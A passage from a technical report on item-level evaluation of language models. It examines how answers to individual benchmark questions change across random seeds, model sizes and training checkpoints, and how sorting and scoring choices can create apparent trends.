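The proof assumes independently trained networks, but five fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network share their starting point. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined each set of five into a single prediction, which left ten independent predictions per size. Between BERT-Mini and BERT-Large, 4.22% of MNLI items had an observed difference of -0.4 or lower, compared with 0.35% in the baseline. BERT-Large is therefore worse on at least about 3.9% of items, even though its overall accuracy is about ten points higher. On 0.48% of items, every BERT-Mini prediction was right and every BERT-Large prediction was wrong.

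Choosing the threshold that gives the highest bound inflates it slightly. Zhong and colleagues estimate this bias at about 10% of the bound, so a more cautious figure is around 3.5%. But the bound grows as they add networks, from 1.9% with two pretraining seeds per size to 3.1% with six and 4.0% with ten, which suggests that the true share is higher still. The standard alternative of testing each item separately for significance, then correcting for the number of tests, finds only 1.9% with ten seeds and nothing with two.

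The bounds for all three tasks are available only from a less strict calculation that treats the 50 networks as independent:

| Task | Overall accuracy, Mini to Large | Items that improve, at least | Items that get worse, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% to 83.8% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| QQP | 87.3% to 91.0% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% to 94.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

These numbers count any fall in instance accuracy, and they depend on the difference in size between the models. From BERT-Base to BERT-Large, instance accuracy falls on at least 1.2% of MNLI items by the stricter method.

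### Wrong labels and repeated gains

A larger model might seem worse on an item only because the item is mislabeled. To check this, Zhong and colleagues looked at items that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong. For each task, the first author judged the labels of 100 items, some of these and some ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. On MNLI, he judged 66% of the labels correct and 9% wrong for the items where the larger model did worse, compared with 86% and 5% for ordinary items. He found the rest debatable or unclear. The share he judged correct was 60% on QQP and 55% on SST-2, compared with 87% and 88% for ordinary items.

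Faulty labels therefore explain some of the losses, but not most. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 50 items per task, but the second author repeated the exercise and reached the same qualitative conclusion. Neither author could find a pattern among the correctly labelled items that got worse. The section on items that get worse before they get better discusses possible causes.

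Items that improve more at one step in model size also tend to improve more at the next. When Zhong and colleagues compared only items with similar instance accuracy at the Medium size, the correlations between the two improvements on MNLI were all positive. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.33 for Mini to Medium to Large, and from 0.07 to 0.40 for Small to Medium to Base, where the gap in size is smaller. Without this restriction, an item's improvement from Mini to Medium had no correlation with its improvement from Medium to Large, but an item that has already gone from 0 to 1 can't improve further, which pushes the correlation down.

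Among items with the same accuracy at the middle size, a positive correlation between earlier and later gains is some evidence that items' curves differ in shape as well as position. If all items followed the same logistic curve at different positions, these items would have the same expected gains before and after the middle size, so their gains would not correlate. A positive correlation suggests that accuracy rises steeply around the middle size on some items and is nearly flat or falling on others. But even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in later gains, so an item's past improvement only weakly predicts its next one.

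### When whole runs succeed or fail

Changing the random seed makes a model better on some MNLI items and worse on others, but on some tasks it moves success on nearly all items in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on addition with 200 seeds and on counting with 250, then tested them on sequences longer than those in training. At many network sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of failed runs and one of successful runs. As network size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped at a certain size.

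Training only one network per size can produce either a smooth or an abrupt curve. The score changes gradually when successive networks come from the same cluster, and jumps when a network from the failed cluster is followed by one from the successful cluster. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick seeds that gave an almost straight line and others that gave a sudden breakthrough. Reusing a seed number at every size doesn't prevent this, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

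The addition results still showed a real threshold, a minimum size below which no network managed the longer sums. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts of a network that combine information from different positions in the text). These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded, so an experimenter with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high.

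The runs also formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in each addition answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's explanation of emergence, that strict scoring makes smooth progress look sudden, therefore can't explain these clusters.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because training one from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead randomized the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then retrained the models with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a cluster near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or above, while the larger model's runs all scored around or above the guessing level. The runs near 0% had not learned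 to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects learning the format more than knowing the answers. The runs were also not fully independent, since they shared most of their starting weights.

Although these scores are for whole tasks, they imply a curve for a single item under a simple assumption. If a share s of runs succeed at the task, and successful and failed runs solve the item with probabilities a and b, then

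p = s × a + (1 - s) × b.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0, increasing s from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the item's success probability from 0.18 to 0.72. This probability rises gradually if s does, but any one network either almost always solves the item and most others in the task, or never solves them. The success probability can also fall. On the counting task, the share of successful runs initially fell as networks got wider, so average accuracy dropped before it recovered, even though the successful runs kept getting more accurate.

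Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a similar split. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs at about 84.5% and two at about 47% would give these values, and the model averaged 84% on another version of the task. The most likely explanation is that two of the five runs failed to learn the task at all.

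Where no run collapsed, the results resembled those for BERT. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points, but pairs of networks gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. Pairs disagreed on 1.9% of items in SST-2 and 32% in COPA, a small test of cause and effect. Zhou and colleagues also report that pairs of networks were both right on 52% of items in MRPC, a paraphrase test. That figure must be a mistake, because two networks that are each right on about 90% of items must both be right on at least about 80%.

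The variation in a benchmark score between seeds can show that items move together. The usual standard error for a score reflects only the choice of test questions, and equals √(A(1 - A)/n) for an accuracy of A on n questions. If items flip independently, the standard deviation between seeds can't exceed this, because v, the items' average variance between seeds, is never larger than A(1 - A). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and testing it on a fixed benchmark with greedy decoding. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual standard error, so some seeds must have shifted many items in the same direction.

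### Agreement between generative models

BERT chooses among fixed labels after fine-tuning, whereas generative models can answer questions without it. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared the networks' answers to individual multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

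κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5 for the rest of training. If networks choose each of four options equally often, two networks would agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two with the same design and training text agree on 62.5%.

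The Pythia networks agreed much less than BERT networks do. BERT-Large networks pretrained with different seeds got the same mark on 89.9% of MNLI items, a kappa of about 0.63 after correcting for chance agreement. The comparison is imperfect because two Pythia networks that choose different wrong options disagree in their answers but get the same mark. The BERT networks had also been trained on about 350,000 labelled MNLI examples, while the Pythia networks had no training specific to the science questions.

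Overall accuracy was mostly consistent across the Pythia seeds, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. An evaluator who trained only one of those two would have underestimated what models of that size can do, and performance on many items would have seemed to get worse with scale.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured disagreement between the same Pythia networks without scoring any answers. At each of 4,662 positions in a text, they compared the probabilities that networks with different seeds assigned to every possible next token. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. After a period of divergence, the larger networks had grown more alike by the end of training,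 but the smallest had not. One of their five seeds produced one of the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs, so stable networks of that size may be more alike than the measurements suggest.

Frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" had similar probabilities across seeds. The probabilities of rare words, nouns and verbs varied far more, and on rare tokens the finished networks differed more than they had before training began. Answers to factual questions are often names or other uncommon words, so the seed may affect benchmark items more than it affects the average token. This would be hard to detect from the average loss, which improved steadily even while the networks were diverging.

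Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest repeated pretraining experiment covered here, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation of scores across the ten runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints, was 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.80 on ARC-Challenge. They do not report how often the runs agreed on single items.

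The relation between v and overall accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many items one network gets right and another gets wrong. If items flipped independently, two networks would differ in this way on about 9% of the 10,042 HellaSwag items and 15% of the 1,165 ARC-Challenge items. The true shares would be lower if many items flipped in the same direction, and higher if gains on some items tended to accompany losses on others. Still, the estimates are close to the 10% for BERT, so the small variation in these benchmark scores does not imply that a 7-billion-parameter network would get the same items right with a different seed.

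Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous scores because they vary less between seeds relative to their size. On HellaSwag, the average accuracy was 608 times its standard deviation, while the average probability of the answer was 1,921 times its standard deviation. But both averages include the 25% that a network would get by guessing. After subtracting it, the ratios become about 390 for accuracy and 230 for probability, so accuracy is the less noisy measure. On ARC-Challenge, probability is still less noisy after the same correction, but its ratio falls from 382 to 26, compared with 17 for accuracy. Using probabilities therefore reduces seed noise on some benchmarks but cannot always replace retraining.

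Repeating only the end of training takes less compute than retraining from scratch but captures less of the variation. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers ran the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each time on a separate set of data. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while single benchmarks varied by up to 0.9 points. These numbers probably understate the difference between fully independent runs, because the three versions shared the first 90% of their training.

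### Do the BERT results hold for large generative models?

The general finding that seeds change many individual answers but barely change average scores very likely applies to other models. It appears in networks with different designs, in tests with and without fine-tuning, and, less directly, at 7 billion parameters. The size of the effect is harder to generalize, partly because most of the randomness in the BERT results came from fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues split the variance of each item's mark into parts due to the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. On MNLI, the pretraining part fell from 0.017 for BERT-Mini to 0.007 for BERT-Large, while the fine-tuning part rose from 0.036 to 0.043.

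If pretraining variance keeps shrinking as models grow, two very large models fresh from pretraining may agree on most items. The growing similarity of the larger Pythia networks also suggests this. But although BERT-Large had less pretraining variance than BERT-Base on all three tasks, the order of the smaller sizes depended on the task and the scoring rule. Developers also usually fine-tune generative models before release, which adds a source of variation that grew with size in BERT.

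How much seeds disagree on an item can also depend on how the model generates its answer. Suppose an item has two plausible answers, and the right one's log-likelihood is 0.1 below the wrong one's in one network and 0.1 above it in another. The first network fails the item under greedy decoding and the second solves it, but under sampling at a temperature of 1 their pass rates are 47.5% and 52.5%. Near-ties like this could cause much of the disagreement between seeds. If so, pass rates would be far more stable across seeds than greedy results, and many samples from one network could give a good estimate of the item's curve. If the networks instead fall into two clusters, as on Zhao and colleagues' tasks, no amount of sampling from one network will show how the other cluster performs.

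The 4% figure for MNLI items that got worse comes from fine-tuned classifiers, so it is weak evidence of the share to expect on a mathematics or programming benchmark. Measuring that share would take fewer than fifty networks of each size. With Zhong and colleagues' method, two pretraining seeds per size, each fine-tuned five times, were enough to show that at least 1.9% of items got worse between BERT-Mini and BERT-Large. A developer could therefore apply the method to a family of generative models for about twice the usual cost of pretraining, although so few runs could miss a small share of worsening items.

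## Gains and losses of single items during training

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, but developers usually save many checkpoints of a single run, and an evaluator can test each one on the same items. The results for each item show whether the model keeps solving it after first getting it right.

A gain is a change in the model's answer to an item from wrong to right between one tested checkpoint and the next, and a loss is a change from right to wrong. An item has a stable solution from a given checkpoint if the model answers it correctly at that checkpoint and every later one. Between consecutive tested checkpoints, accuracy on a test of n items changes by (gains - losses)/n.

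The method of tracking gains and losses on single items comes from image classification. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) defined a forgetting event as a training example going from correctly to incorrectly classified. They found that networks forgot some examples often and others never. These examples were part of the training data, whereas benchmark items are supposed to be new to the model.

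Suppose an item's marks at twelve evenly spaced checkpoints are 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Solved at the first right answer | Checkpoint 3 |
| Solved at the first of two right answers in a row | Checkpoint 6 |
| Stable solution | Checkpoint 9 |
| Flips, testing all twelve checkpoints | 3 gains, 2 losses |
| Flips, testing every second checkpoint (2, 4, ... 12) | 2 gains, 1 loss |
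| Flips, testing every third checkpoint (3, 6, 9, 12) | None, right every time |

If training had stopped at checkpoint 8, the same item would count as forgotten. The stability rule is also easy to meet by luck, because it only requires a right answer at the last checkpoint. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering an item correctly at each checkpoint, the item would have a "stable" solution half of the time. Requiring right answers at the last five checkpoints would reduce that to 3%.

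### Learning curves for a million tokens

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked single predictions instead of benchmark items. They trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. Each run lasted a million steps, or about 33 billion tokens, which is more than six passes over the text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 apart at the end.

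The researchers measured the surprisal of a million tokens from text outside the training set at every checkpoint. Surprisal is the loss on a token in base-2 logarithms, so each extra bit halves the probability the model gives that token. Because the curves for single tokens are jagged, the researchers fitted a smoothed line of 25 segments to each one. They then calculated four numbers for each curve and checked how well these correlated between runs.

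| Measure | Calculation | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Mean surprisal over the last quarter of training | 0.98 |
| Age of acquisition | Logarithm of the step at which the fitted line first gets halfway from chance to its lowest point | 0.84 |
| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises along the fitted line | 0.79 |
| Variability | Standard deviation of surprisal over the last quarter | 0.65 |

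The threshold for acquisition is far below what would count as success on a benchmark item. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is 15.6 bits. If a token's surprisal eventually falls to 1 bit (a probability of 50%), the threshold is the halfway point, 8.3 bits, or a probability of about 0.3%. The measure also assigns an age of acquisition to tokens that the models never learn. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens with very early ages and very improbable wording, and for 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%.

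The forgetting they measured can be large. Of the most forgettable 5% of tokens, 269 also ended in the best-predicted 5%. For 92% of those 269, surprisal suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered, so the token's probability fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value before coming back. Such recoveries are rare, since about 2,500 of the million tokens would fall into both groups, rather than 269, if forgettability and final surprisal were unrelated.

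The five runs started from different weights and used the training text in different orders, yet they tended to forget the same tokens, so random noise in one run can't explain most of this. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning depends on what the model has learned before. Early in training, the models' predictions resembled word frequencies, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, and later those of longer sequences. A token that fits a crude rule may therefore lose probability when the model adopts a better one. The researchers also report that a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other curves. This similarity is weaker evidence of shared dips, since curves that end at the same level will also be close.

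Word statistics predict when a token is learned much better than they predict forgetting. A token's frequency accounts for 76% of the variation in age of acquisition but only 8% of the variation in forgettability. Even combined, all six text features tested account for just 27% of the variation in forgettability. A rise in surprisal is not always a loss of skill, because most web text could reasonably continue in several ways.

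### Flips on benchmark questions

A loss on a benchmark question is easier to interpret because these questions usually have one right answer. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They had 1,017 checkpoints for each of the four smaller models and 523 for each larger one. On randomly chosen questions about common sense, logical inference and exam subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model's answers often alternated between right and wrong. Its answers to some questions settled, but many kept flipping well beyond early training.

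They measured this by averaging the absolute change in score between successive checkpoints over the last fifth of training. For a question marked 0 or 1, this is the number of flips divided by the number of intervals, which would be 5/11 for the invented sequence above. The average did not consistently fall as model size increased. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the larger models because their batches were twice as large, so their successive checkpoints were about 4.2 billion tokens apart, compared with 2.1 billion for the smaller models.

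Only a small part of this movement shows in the benchmark score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. A range of that size among 30 values suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If items flipped independently, the formula from the previous section would imply that two of these checkpoints get different marks on about 4% of the items, or nearly 50 questions. The estimate is rough because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training.

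Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks on which scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer with only one run can therefore tell which benchmarks are likely to vary more between runs. The correlation doesn't mean that scores vary as much between checkpoints as they do between runs.

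A model sometimes gains or loses hundreds of items together. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model saw a series of sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern, so it had to calculate instead of continuing the sequence. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test had 494 questions, so the model lost about 400 items and then gained about 400.

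Average scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed steady, so they would have revealed none of this. The collapse was also more than a near-tie between answers. A single further training step hardly changed the probabilities, and the swings remained when Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They think that circuits for copying a pattern compete with circuits for doing the task, and that which prevails depends on recent training data. Swings this large are probably unusual on standard benchmarks, because they designed the questions to have one very tempting wrong answer.

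### How much do models forget during fine-tuning?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, counted flips during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They saved eight checkpoints per run and tested them with greedy decoding. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers.

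| Benchmark | Right at the final checkpoint | Right at one or more checkpoints | Right earlier but wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

The last column gives percentages of all questions. The paper's abstract describes the same measure as a percentage of final errors, which would be larger, at about 32% for OlympiadBench and 60% for MATH-500.

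The GPQA result is poor evidence of forgetting. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once and wrong at the end on 65% of the questions. Li and colleagues report lower values than this for every model on GPQA, with a maximum of 56.1%. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation on the other two benchmarks, where the model writes its own answer.

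Sampling gives better evidence that some of the losses were real. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Li and colleagues compared 64 answers from the final checkpoint with 64 answers spread over all eight checkpoints. Spreading the answers added more than 19 percentage points, or about six problems, to the share solved at least once. If the losses came only from near-ties under greedy decoding, 64 samples from the final checkpoint would have included correct answers to those problems too. The underlying drops may still be small in absolute terms, since a fall in pass rate from 5% to 0.5% reduces the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts from 96% to 27%.

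A released fine-tuned model can fail questions that its base model solved, even when its overall score is higher. OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, against 42.5% for its base model, but it failed some questions that the base model had solved, and these made up 9.2% of the benchmark. The questions that only the fine-tuned model solved must therefore have made up 23.3%.

### Separating forgetting from evaluation noise

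Many flips happen on items whose margin is already close to zero, where a tiny change is enough to flip the answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made slight changes to French test questions and sorted the questions each model originally answered correctly by the gap between its two highest option probabilities. Across six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and two strengths of editing, the quarter with the smallest gaps accounted for 63% to 97% of the changes from right to wrong, compared with the 25% expected if flips were unrelated to the margin.

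Successive checkpoints can respond differently to a prompt's wording, so an item lost under one wording may be gained under another. The order of the options can have the same effect. If a bias toward position A adds 0.3 to that option's log-likelihood at one checkpoint and nothing at the next, every item whose correct option is A and whose margin was between 0 and 0.3 will become wrong, although the model's knowledge has not changed. An evaluator can detect this by testing several wordings, rotating the options, and counting a loss only if the average margin changed sign.

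The same model can give different greedy answers to the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which other requests the computer processes in the same batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics processors also affect the answers. The common BF16 format keeps only about eight binary digits of precision. If a program stores token scores between 16 and 32 in that format, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.03 and 20.05 become equal. The more precise FP32 format nearly eliminated the variation.

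Rounding matters most for long answers. If one token in 5,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to change it, two runs of the same checkpoint will almost never differ on a one-token answer, but they will diverge on a 5,000-token solution about 63% of the time. Many of these solutions may still reach the same final answer.

On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses also produce losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many to expect and subtracts them. For example, a model that always answers 20% of the items correctly on a four-option test and guesses the rest has an accuracy of 40%. If it guesses independently at two checkpoints, 15% of all items will go from right to wrong without any forgetting. Real models often favour the same wrong option at neighbouring checkpoints, so the true number will usually be lower.

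The most direct check is to sample each item repeatedly at both checkpoints. A drop in pass rate from 60% to 40% is only about 1.3 standard errors with 20 samples per checkpoint, but 2.9 with 100. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applied this kind of test to successive versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found reliable changes on 21% of the items for a minor Llama update and 28% for a new generation of Qwen. A single greedy answer can miss real changes as well as show false ones. Testing each item once would have missed 42% of the items that reliably changed.

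### What averaging and continuous scores do to the count

Nishida and colleagues combined the most recent checkpoints in two ways: averaging their weights into a single model, and taking a majority vote among their answers. With windows of 2 to 20 checkpoints, both methods reduced the flips on single questions, and larger windows reduced them more. Voting stabilised results on single questions better, while weight averaging improved the average score more. At one window size, weight averaging raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 and cut the standard deviation from 0.006 to 0.004.

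Taking a majority vote over the latest five checkpoints reduces flips partly because successive windows share four of their five checkpoints. Suppose a model has an independent 70% chance of answering an item correctly at each checkpoint. The item's result then changes between consecutive checkpoints 42% of the time, while the majority vote changes only 11% of the time. Votes from two separate groups of five checkpoints still differ 27% of the time. Voting also changes the probability of success, raising it from 70% to 84% in this example and lowering it from 30% to 16% for an item the model usually gets wrong. An item's curve therefore looks sharper after voting, for much the same reason that it does at a low sampling temperature.

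Averaging checkpoints can't remove a change that affects a whole stretch of training. When Wen and colleagues merged five consecutive checkpoints along the swings in OLMo3-32B's accuracy, the swings shrank but did not disappear.

Researchers can also average scores across checkpoints without changing the models. An item that is right at 18 of the last 20 checkpoints then scores 0.9, and one late loss has little effect. Heineman and colleagues averaged benchmark scores this way when using small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. On the average of 30 tasks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) instead chose items to suit each checkpoint's estimated ability, which reduced the total variation in scores by roughly half to seven-eighths compared with random items. The scores become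 steadier, but single items still switch between right and wrong as often as before.

A continuous score has no flips to count unless the evaluator sets a threshold, such as a drop of two standard deviations. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, which is the surprisal of the right answer divided by its length in bytes. They divided the spread of scores between models by the noise between checkpoints. Switching from the usual scores to bits per byte raised this ratio from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. But bits per byte leaves out the wrong answers, so it can improve between two checkpoints even when the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

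### Training time and model size

Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards the end of a training run. The weights then change less between checkpoints, and even items with tiny margins should stop flipping between right and wrong. A long string of right answers at the end can therefore mean that the model has nearly stopped changing. Finished models of different sizes have normally all completed their schedules, so a difference between two of them doesn't come from one being at an earlier stage of training.

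The learning rate affects both gains and losses when training continues on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that even the models that adapted most readily later missed 9% to 16% of the true-or-false questions about the earlier period that they had originally answered correctly, although their average scores on such questions stayed flat or improved. Models with more gains also had more losses (a correlation of 0.68), and the balance was best at intermediate learning rates. Guessing probably inflates both counts, since each question has only two options.

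*LMEnt* (2025) counted the facts that a model learned or forgot between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart during ordinary pretraining. The percentage of facts learned did not fall with the learning rate and was highest in the last interval. The model also continued to forget facts, so a lower learning rate doesn't guarantee that results on single items have stopped changing.

Data order matters because models forget part of what they have recently read. *Hubble* (2025) inserted test passages into the training text up to 256 times. Performance on these passages rose during the insertions, peaked after the last one and then declined. Models that saw the passages late in training remembered them better than models that saw them early. A model may therefore start getting an item wrong simply because it read the relevant text longer ago. If models of different sizes read the same text in the same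 order, this forgetting affects them all at the same point in training, though larger models may forget less.

Some evidence supports using training time as a guide to size. Xia and colleagues followed OPT models through training and found that models of different sizes made similar predictions at the same perplexity on held-out text. On tokens where perplexity rose after the first tenth of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training, larger models' perplexity first rose and then fell. If a small model gets worse on an item late in training, a larger model may therefore get worse and then recover. However, the study's rules for classifying tokens as improving, worsening or flat covered only about 60% of the tokens and excluded the ones that fluctuated most.

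The number of flips is harder to generalize from one model size to another. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that an early checkpoint of OLMo-1B fluctuated much more while learning new facts than later checkpoints or the 7-billion-parameter version did. On some of Wen and colleagues' tasks, the larger model flipped more. OLMo3-7B followed the misleading pattern throughout training and so had almost no flips, while the 32-billion-parameter model often solved the task and then failed it again. An item flips most when its margin is near zero, and different items have margins near zero in a larger model. Few flips can mean either that a model has mastered an item or that it is far from solving it.

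## Items that get worse before they get better

A larger fully trained model can also fail items that a smaller one solved. BERT-Large did worse than BERT-Mini on at least about 4% of MNLI items, and OpenAI noted in its GPT-4 forecast that performance on an individual problem can occasionally fall with scale. Neither study tested such items on much larger models to see whether success recovers. If it does, the item response curve is U-shaped, and an evaluator who stops testing near the bottom of the curve will underestimate the next model.

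### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024) make the broadest claim that such curves are common, in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions by difficulty into ten groups of about 1,400. As scale increased, performance on the hard groups fell and then rose, while performance on the easy groups rose, dipped and rose again. Gains on one set offset losses on the other, so the average stayed flat until the dip on the easy questions ended, and then it climbed. On this account, MMLU's emergence threshold is the scale at which the opposite trends stop cancelling out, and no ability has to appear suddenly at that scale.

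Wu and Lo report results for groups of questions because the results for single questions were too noisy. A group average still sets a minimum on the share of questions that got worse. If the average chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, it must have fallen on at least 10% of the questions, because no question can lose more than 100 points. If every question starts at 25%, the success rate of blind guessing, none can lose more than 25 points, so the minimum rises to 40%.

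Their score is not a chance of success, however. It is a version of the Brier score that looks only at the right option. If q is that option's choice-normalised probability, the error on a question is (1 - q)², and over a group of questions

average error = (1 - average q)² + variance of q.

The error can therefore grow when q varies more between questions, even if its average stays the same. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.25 on every question has an average error of 0.56. A model that gives it 0.05 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half has the same average q, but an average error of 0.60. If larger models put more of their probability on a single option, part of the decline on hard questions could come from this wider spread in q. Wu and Lo's appendices are consistent with this explanation, since the U-shape fades under other measures of performance.

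The pattern is also missing from three ordinary tasks they examined, so hard questions don't follow a U-shape in general. This doesn't contradict their explanation of emergence.

Wu and Lo used this pattern to build a forecasting method. It divides a task's questions into easy and hard, fits a separate polynomial to each set using only models below the threshold, extends both curves to larger models and combines them. According to Berti and colleagues, the method predicted results on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian better than the usual S-shaped curves did.

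The polynomial's success in forecasting a recovery is weaker evidence for the U-shape than it may seem, because a polynomial can produce a recovery by itself. If the score on hard questions is 0.25, 0.18 and 0.15 at three evenly spaced scales, a parabola through those points continues with 0.16, 0.21 and 0.30. A curve whose losses keep shrinking by the same factor also passes through all three points, but it levels off near 0.13. The small models' results fit both curves equally well, so the forecast of a recovery comes from the choice of a parabola. Testing the method on tasks already known to have a threshold also favours the curve that turns upward.

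### How sorting by score can create a trend

Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted the trend in those same models' scores. Chance alone can produce every feature of their result with this design.

Suppose six models of increasing size are tested on four-option questions that are all equally hard. The four smallest do no better than chance, so the probability they give the correct option averages 0.25 and varies randomly from question to question. Larger models give more extreme probabilities, so the standard deviation rises with size, from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. An evaluator averages the correct option's probability on each question over these four models, labels the lowest tenth of questions "hardest" and the highest tenth "easiest", and plots both groups' averages for all six models.

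| Model | Used for sorting | All questions | "Hardest" tenth | "Easiest" tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 5 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The "hardest" questions get worse and then recover, the "easiest" improve, dip and improve again, and the overall average stays flat before it climbs. The evaluator has merely collected the questions on which the first four models were unlucky in one group and those on which they were lucky in the other. If the scores vary independently and normally, with standard deviation σ_j for model j, the shift for that model in either extreme tenth is about

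1.75 σ_j² / √(σ_1² + σ_2² + ... + σ_m²).

The fourth model has the largest σ, so luck in its scores influences the sorting the most, and its scores shift the most. None of this luck carries over to the fifth model.

Averaging over more models weakens the effect. If thirty small models had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.09, the shift would be only about 0.03. But models that share a design or training text tend to make the same mistakes, so thirty models may provide far fewer than thirty independent results. Sorting probably exaggerates Wu and Lo's curves, but it is unclear by how much.

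An evaluator could settle this by sorting the questions by the scores of half the models and plotting only the other half's scores. Each model family would have to stay in one half, so that quirks its members share couldn't affect both the sorting and the plot. In the example above, a second set of small models would average 0.25 on both the "hardest" and the "easiest" questions. Any dip that remained would have to come from something about the questions that unrelated models respond to in the same way. Wu and Lo don't report such a split, and nobody seems to have published one since.

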